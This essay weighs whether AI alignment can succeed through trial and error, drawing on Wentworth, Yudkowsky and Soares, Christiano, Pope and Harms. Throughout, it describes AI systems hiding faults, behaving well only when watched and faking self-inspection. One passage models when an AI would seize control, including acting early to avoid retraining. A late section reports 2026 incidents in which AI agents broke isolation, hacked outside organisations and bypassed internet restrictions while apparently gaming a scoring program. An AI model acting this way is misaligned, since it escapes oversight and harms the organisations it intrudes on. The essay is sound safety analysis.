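Developers can keep patching a model for years if each fault is visible, does limited harm, and leaves people able to try again. Most people who expect post-hoc safety to fail for advanced AI would accept that it has worked reasonably well for chatbots. They doubt that the worst faults will be visible in time, or that anyone will get another chance after missing one.

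### How iteration can fail unnoticed

In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth asks when this process fails. He thinks humanity will probably survive if developers can align AI by iteration, so he wants researchers to concentrate on cases where iteration fails. This is a sensible way to choose research problems, but it gives no estimate of how likely those cases are.

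In his simplest case, the process itself hides the problem. A software executive, worried about errors, pays his programmers for every change that reduces error messages on his dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase them. They end up making the program fail without a message. Customers still suffer the errors, but the executive no longer sees them, so nobody fixes them. This can happen without any programmer planning it, because programmers are also paid for changes that happen to hide errors.

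Wentworth thinks RLHF works like the executive's bonus. Training favours whichever answers people rate highly, including those whose faults they overlooked. Some problems go away, but the rest become harder to see. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods for this reason. That seems too strong, since raters' mistakes have also produced faults that developers later found and measured, such as sycophancy. But OpenAI's researchers ran into the problem he fears in their work on metagaming, where they could not tell whether safety training had removed the behaviour or only the sign of it.

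He considers the objection that companies routinely reward people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. He answers that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century capabilities. His argument therefore depends on AI becoming far more dangerous than earlier technology. Most people in this dispute expect that, but a reader who doesn't will find the executive's dashboard much less worrying.

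Iteration can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. It works as promised, he publishes the plans, and it never occurs to him to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have told him if he had asked, but testing how well the generator works would not have led him to ask.

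Leaded petrol is his milder, real example. It made engines run more smoothly, and in his account its effects on people's brains appeared only after decades of large-scale use, so no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed them. The danger was less hidden than this suggests. Several workers died making the additive in 1924, and within a year public health scientists were warning about the exhaust. They knew what to look for but could not prove that small doses did harm, and the companies carried on.

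### Before and after an AI could win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, expands on its central argument that developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist correction. The alignment must then hold when the AI could win a conflict with humanity if it chose to. Developers can safely run experiments only before the AI has that power, but humanity's survival depends on whether the alignment holds afterwards.

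They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the job. The trial also doesn't give him the option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament, which is very different from bullying a few neighbours.

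Such a trial can be very weak evidence. Suppose Bob is equally likely to be honest or a would-be tyrant. An honest man gets through the trial without any apparent abuse 99% of the time, and a tyrant who knows he is on trial does so 95% of the time. A clean trial then raises the chance that Bob is honest only from 50% to 51%. If tyrants were caught half the time, five independent clean trials would raise it from 50% to 97%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mainly on how often a bad candidate fails the test, and language models are already good at distinguishing tests from real use.

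One could try to make a weaker AI believe that it can seize power, and train it not to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI stupid enough to be fooled is not the AI that will see real options for seizing power. Being told that you have a weapon also differs from having built one and understanding it in detail. A good enough theory of how minds work might account for these differences, but the first proper test of that theory would come in the situation where it had to be right.

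They recommend that people who find this demand unscientific talk to the designers of space probes, who cannot test a probe in the conditions it will meet or send a mechanic to repair it. Engineers sometimes succeed under these constraints when they have robust tools and theories that predict well. The comparison works better for testing than for repair. When the main antenna of Galileo, a probe bound for Jupiter, failed to open properly in 1991, engineers saved much of the mission by sending it new software. A misaligned AI, unlike a probe, might resist such a correction. Designers can also build another probe after one fails completely, but they might not survive a complete failure with AI.

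Yudkowsky and Soares also take an example from physics. Newton's mechanics predicted almost everything well for two centuries, but it would have been useless for sending a parcel between the stars at close to the speed of light. One of the few early hints was that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than the theory predicted. An astronomer who reported this in 1859 had an ordinary explanation, that an undiscovered planet might be responsible, and nobody had the right one until Einstein in 1915. The example shows that a long run of successes can't rule out alignment methods breaking down at high levels of ability. It doesn't show that they will, since plenty of theories keep working outside the range where people first tested them.

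### What developers can learn before the critical try

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, gave the best-known reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first use of an AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe if misaligned. But he says Yudkowsky conflates this with the claim that developers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which he rejects. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study them. They can also set standards for understanding a network's internals and see that they don't yet meet those standards.

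He also thinks the critical try will resemble earlier ones more closely than Yudkowsky expects. Developers will keep training their systems as they gradually become more intelligent, so nobody will have to align a weak AI and then hope the alignment survives one enormous leap in intelligence. An AI that hid its abilities while waiting for a chance to strike would do badly in training, which rewards impressive performance. He thinks AI systems will help significantly with alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous.

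Even so, at about the same time he put the risk of humanity losing control through misaligned AI at around 20%. He pointed out that people usually settle hard technical arguments by having their failures "thrown in our face". But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less.

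De Havilland could not go on selling an airliner that broke up in the air, whether or not the company had good habits, but an AI company can sell a model that is aligned well enough for today's customers even if it has faults that would be disastrous in a stronger model.

The loss of the Titan, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*, seems to illustrate Christiano's point, although Yudkowsky and Soares use it to support their own in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*. OceanGate, the company that built it, fitted sensors to the carbon-fibre hull and assured critics that they would warn of any failure. In January 2018 its director of marine operations told managers that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds. The company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded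 a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate made a few more deep dives, and in June 2023 the hull collapsed, killing everyone on board.

Outside experts had warned the company years earlier, so the knowledge existed and the managers ignored it. This counts against the lesson Yudkowsky and Soares draw, that warning signs are useless to people who lack the theory to read them. But they are right that AI is in a worse position in one way, because nobody could say with comparable confidence which measurement would mean it was time to stop.

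Yudkowsky (2016) discussed whether evidence could settle such disagreements. When someone suggested to him that it was an empirical question which alignment problems would prove hard, he answered that he was nervous about whether the difference between them would be "testable before the mission-critical stage". Simple systems might behave badly in ways that greater intelligence would fix, or behave well in ways that would not last as they became more intelligent. This is a fair worry, but it applies to both optimistic and pessimistic predictions.

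### Whether experiments are enough without a theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, criticised Christiano's list in a later review. She agrees that experiments are valuable, but thinks they are most valuable to people who have a theory to interpret the results and extend them to new cases. Nobody has such a theory for how neural networks generalise. Researchers will learn something about this as they build stronger systems, but she worries that they won't learn enough in time.

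She also doubts that progress will stay gradual. Christiano had once modelled AI progress by supposing that its speed grows with the square of the level already reached. If *x* is the level of ability and *k* is a constant, then

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²

Starting from a level *x*₀, this curve becomes infinitely steep after a time 1/(*kx*₀), at which point the model no longer describes anything real. Kosoy suggests that a new kind of AI, better suited to improving itself, could overtake the old kind along a steeper curve. If *k* became ten times larger at that moment, ability would not jump, but the time left before the curve became infinitely steep would shrink from, say, ten years to one. Developers who had planned to learn from each model before building the next would have far less time to do so. The formula can't be used to forecast whether such a change will happen.

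Her review repeats Yudkowsky's argument that gaps in our understanding of AI should make us more worried, because something a rocket's designer has overlooked is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it fly further on less fuel. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much more hopeful than either of them, had already objected to this in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He compared Yudkowsky to an outside commentator who argues that the rocket is doomed, and said that the rocket's chances improve if the commentator is wrong about something. Both points seem correct, since Yudkowsky's is about mistakes in the design and Pope's is about mistakes in the argument that the design will fail.

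Yudkowsky rejected Kosoy's claim that he expects to solve alignment on paper. He thinks that neither theory nor experiments on weak, safe systems will be enough for people at their current level of intelligence. He wants humanity to stop and find ways to make people more intelligent before continuing. So critics who tell him that engineers have always learned by building are wrong to assume that he demands theory first.

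### Whether small steps close the gap

Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate most work, questions whether there will be a sharp boundary between a "before", when AI is easy to switch off, and an "after", when it can take over the world. It argues that most technologies improve step by step and that there are many stages between these two points. It gives Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody can simply switch the company off but it can't wipe out humanity either. Mechanize expects AI systems to pass through the same middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them. It adds that language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed faults and patched them.

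The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but that does not refute its argument. Gradual progress would give developers more practice, but there would still be a first time that an AI could win. Microsoft also consists of people, whom governments can fine or arrest and who disagree with one another. An AI company's thousands of copies of one model might disagree less.

An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly while its strength grew smoothly. Suppose a misaligned AI gains *G* if it tries to seize control and wins, and loses *L* if it tries and fails. If *p* is its chance of winning, trying is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when

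*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If a misaligned AI has nine times as much to lose as to gain, it will wait until its chance of winning is above 90%, and people will see nothing wrong until then. If those stakes are reversed, it will try once its chance is above 10%. Most such attempts would fail, giving developers the warnings that Mechanize expects. An AI that thought its developer was about to retrain or replace it would have little to lose, so it would act early. Real systems may not calculate like this, but in this model a gradual rise in ability helps developers mainly if misaligned AI systems are reckless or in a hurry.

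Michael Dickens's *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses the history of steam engines to argue that even an easy alignment problem could be fatal. It responds to Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Hubinger had written that if developers only had to train away behaviour that is easy to detect, alignment would be trivial or about as hard as building a steam engine, and that he did not expect them to fail. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but pumps stand still, so decades of experience with them had never shown anyone that a steam engine might need brakes. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle, neglected to give it brakes, and allegedly crashed it into a wall.

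Dickens then describes an AI company that aligns a model that is not quite capable enough to be dangerous, learns to catch its deceptions, and moves on to a much more intelligent one. The old methods fail on the new model. A little tinkering would fix them, but the model gets past the tests that caught its predecessor and escapes before anyone can make the changes. In another version, the company knows how to align the system but skips the work because a rival is close behind.

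Several commenters thought Dickens had misread the comparison. They took "as hard as the steam engine" to describe the total effort in a world where developers don't have to be right the first time. One rightly objected that the possibility of a new catastrophic fault at every step doesn't make one likely at every step, and Dickens's claim that we would "likely still die" goes beyond his argument. (He guessed a 10% chance of extinction if alignment turns out to be easy and also carries over to stronger systems.) The missing brakes are still a good example, though perhaps of a slightly different problem, because Cugnot could have learned what he needed from wagon drivers, who already had ways to slow a heavy load on a hill.

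### Iterating towards an AI that accepts correction

If developers could make an AI corrigible, meaning that it wants people to be able to correct it, mistakes elsewhere in its training would matter much less. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025), Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, considers whether developers could achieve it by trial and error. He thinks trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. He asks only whether people can know in advance that it would fail, as Wentworth believes they can.

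Harms begins with an imaginary AI about as intelligent as a team of a thousand brilliant people. It is roughly corrigible in situations like those it met in training. Its keepers can read its thoughts as ordinary text, study its internal workings, set traps for it and run it slowly. They try to use what they learn to make it more corrigible, while it looks for faults in itself and reports them. He took Wentworth's reasons for failure, grouped them into three and guessed how likely each was to ruin the project: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception or hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility is. The chance of avoiding all three would be

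0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

He offered this as thinking aloud. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the three dangers are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30% if the dangers overlap as much as possible, so that they tend to occur together, or as low as zero if they overlap as little as possible.

A critic replied that Harms had assumed too much at the start. The critic argued that training can select an AI for reports that sound as if it had searched its own mind for faults, but it can select for a real search only through those reports, and faking a search may be easier than doing one. Harms answered by comparing this to testing whether a student understands algebra. No single correct answer shows that the student does, but harder questions, essays and checks for cheating all add evidence. The critic believed that in practice, people who rely on such indirect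 evidence usually turn out not to be measuring what they thought.

Harms is surely right that the tests would provide some evidence. But corrigibility depends on what the AI wants as well as what it can do, and a student who secretly hated algebra might still pass every test. His proposal addresses this by running the AI in conditions where it seems to believe nobody is watching, which works only if the AI actually believes that.

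### Whether the habits of computer security apply

Yudkowsky has long recommended that alignment researchers think like computer security experts, who assume that somebody will look for any weakness and use it. Pope thinks this is a mistake. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study the remaining 1% and the product soon blocks almost nothing. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, nothing in the training process tries to make it fail next time. He considers such a method very close to a full solution. He also remarks that nobody would bring up children by assuming that they are enemies. (One critic answered that parents do put locks on the cupboards.)

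Pope accepts that users may attack a finished model, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. But he says the possibility of such an AI in the future does not make present research adversarial. He thinks researchers should try to avoid creating a hostile AI rather than build a training method that could withstand one.

His critics accept that the training process has no intentions, but think that what it produces matters more. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a 2019 essay, adapts Russell's favourite comparison with bridges. If engineers build an AI "bridge" slightly wrong, it may look for its own weak points, conceal them and wait until it can bring itself down. Anyone who patches each flaw and then relaxes is assuming that nothing more intelligent is looking for the next one. The essay also describes a prison where guards start watching prisoners work in one office block.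 The prisoners do better work there and move their tunnel to the next block.

*Where does adversarial pressure come from* gives a way to tell when security habits apply. A developer relies on assumptions, such as that the training data contains only good behaviour or that tests will catch anything bad. If one of them is false, the developer would prefer the AI to be less capable, and the situation has become adversarial even though no one intended it.

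Pope is right about the training process, but his critics are right about the models it produces, so the practical question is how low the failure rate needs to be. Suppose a method works on 99% of models, failures are independent, and developers use it on 30 models. The chance of at least one misaligned model is then about 26%. That would be an excellent record for today's chatbots, but it would be intolerable if each of the 30 could cause an irreversible catastrophe, even if no adversary interferes with the training. A commenter on the 2019 essay proposed much the same compromise, in which developers need very low failure rates because a random failure may create an adversary that resists correction.

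### What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 both companies had to fix failures in which their own systems attacked or reached computers they were supposed to leave alone. Between 11 and 13 July, an attacker broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of hacking ability, and moved to contain them.

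METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published its own investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers was a less important aim.

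OpenAI had begun to change its practices before that report appeared. According to Reuters, it said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "critical" level of its risk scale, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra*, its September account, says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

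On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September the company had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Three days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

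Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations, some as early as April, during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The disclosure date doesn't show when that incident happened, so it is not in itself evidence that the August repairs failed.

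### Two ways to read the record

A defender of trial and error can point out that people discovered these failures, stopped the agents and survived to make changes. Both companies gave up weeks of valuable training. OpenAI's own tests led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, which is how Sam Bowman's plan to build first and correct later is meant to work. The incidents also taught developers that agents they believed to be isolated could find ways to cooperate.

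A critic can point out that OpenAI stopped, strengthened its controls and restarted, but another agent got past a barrier within a month. In July, the company did not identify its agents' part in the attack until a week after the attack ended, four days after the victim had announced it. The Comet airliner likewise returned to service after engineers had repaired the wrong things.

The September failure was much smaller than the July one, which may mean that the new controls helped. But nobody can calculate an improvement in the failure rate from two incidents of different kinds without knowing how many similar runs passed without trouble. GPT-6.1 Astra, the later model, is better evidence for the critics because it still tended to try to go beyond its task. Pauses and stronger barriers can limit what an agent reaches, but they don't by themselves stop it from trying.

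None of these agents was in a position to defeat humanity, so the events are not direct evidence about a critical try. They do suggest that current agents are closer to the reckless AI in the calculation above than to the patient one, since they broke rules for small rewards in ways that people could later reconstruct. This supports Christiano's claim that developers can learn a great deal before a critical try, but less strongly than it seems to, because the record would not include a patient agent or one whose intrusion nobody noticed.

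The incidents count against Pope's picture in one respect. In 2023 he wrote that when clever prompting made ChatGPT misbehave, the hostile effort came from users, not the model. But no user asked the agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. If METR is right about the scoring program, a target and enough skill were all the agents needed to behave like intruders. Their not needing hostile values made little difference to the people defending Hugging Face.

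### A safety case before the next training run

OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should make a safety case before further frontier training. Engineers usually write such a case before people use a system. Writing one before training treats the training itself as dangerous. The September incident gives good reason to do so, because that agent belonged to a model still in training.

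Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a case of this kind has to rest on other evidence. Developers can check in advance whether the computers are cut off from the internet, how quickly the monitors detect an intrusion and who has the authority to stop a run. These are ordinary engineering questions, and the V-model suits them well. A developer could have tested in June whether 1,200 agents were isolated from one another. A claim that the new model will not try to escape is much harder to support, since it depends on evidence from earlier, weaker models. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this is the same untested step from before to after.

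The safety case also needs a reviewer with the authority to reject it. OceanGate argued that its hull was safe and fired an employee who would not accept the argument.
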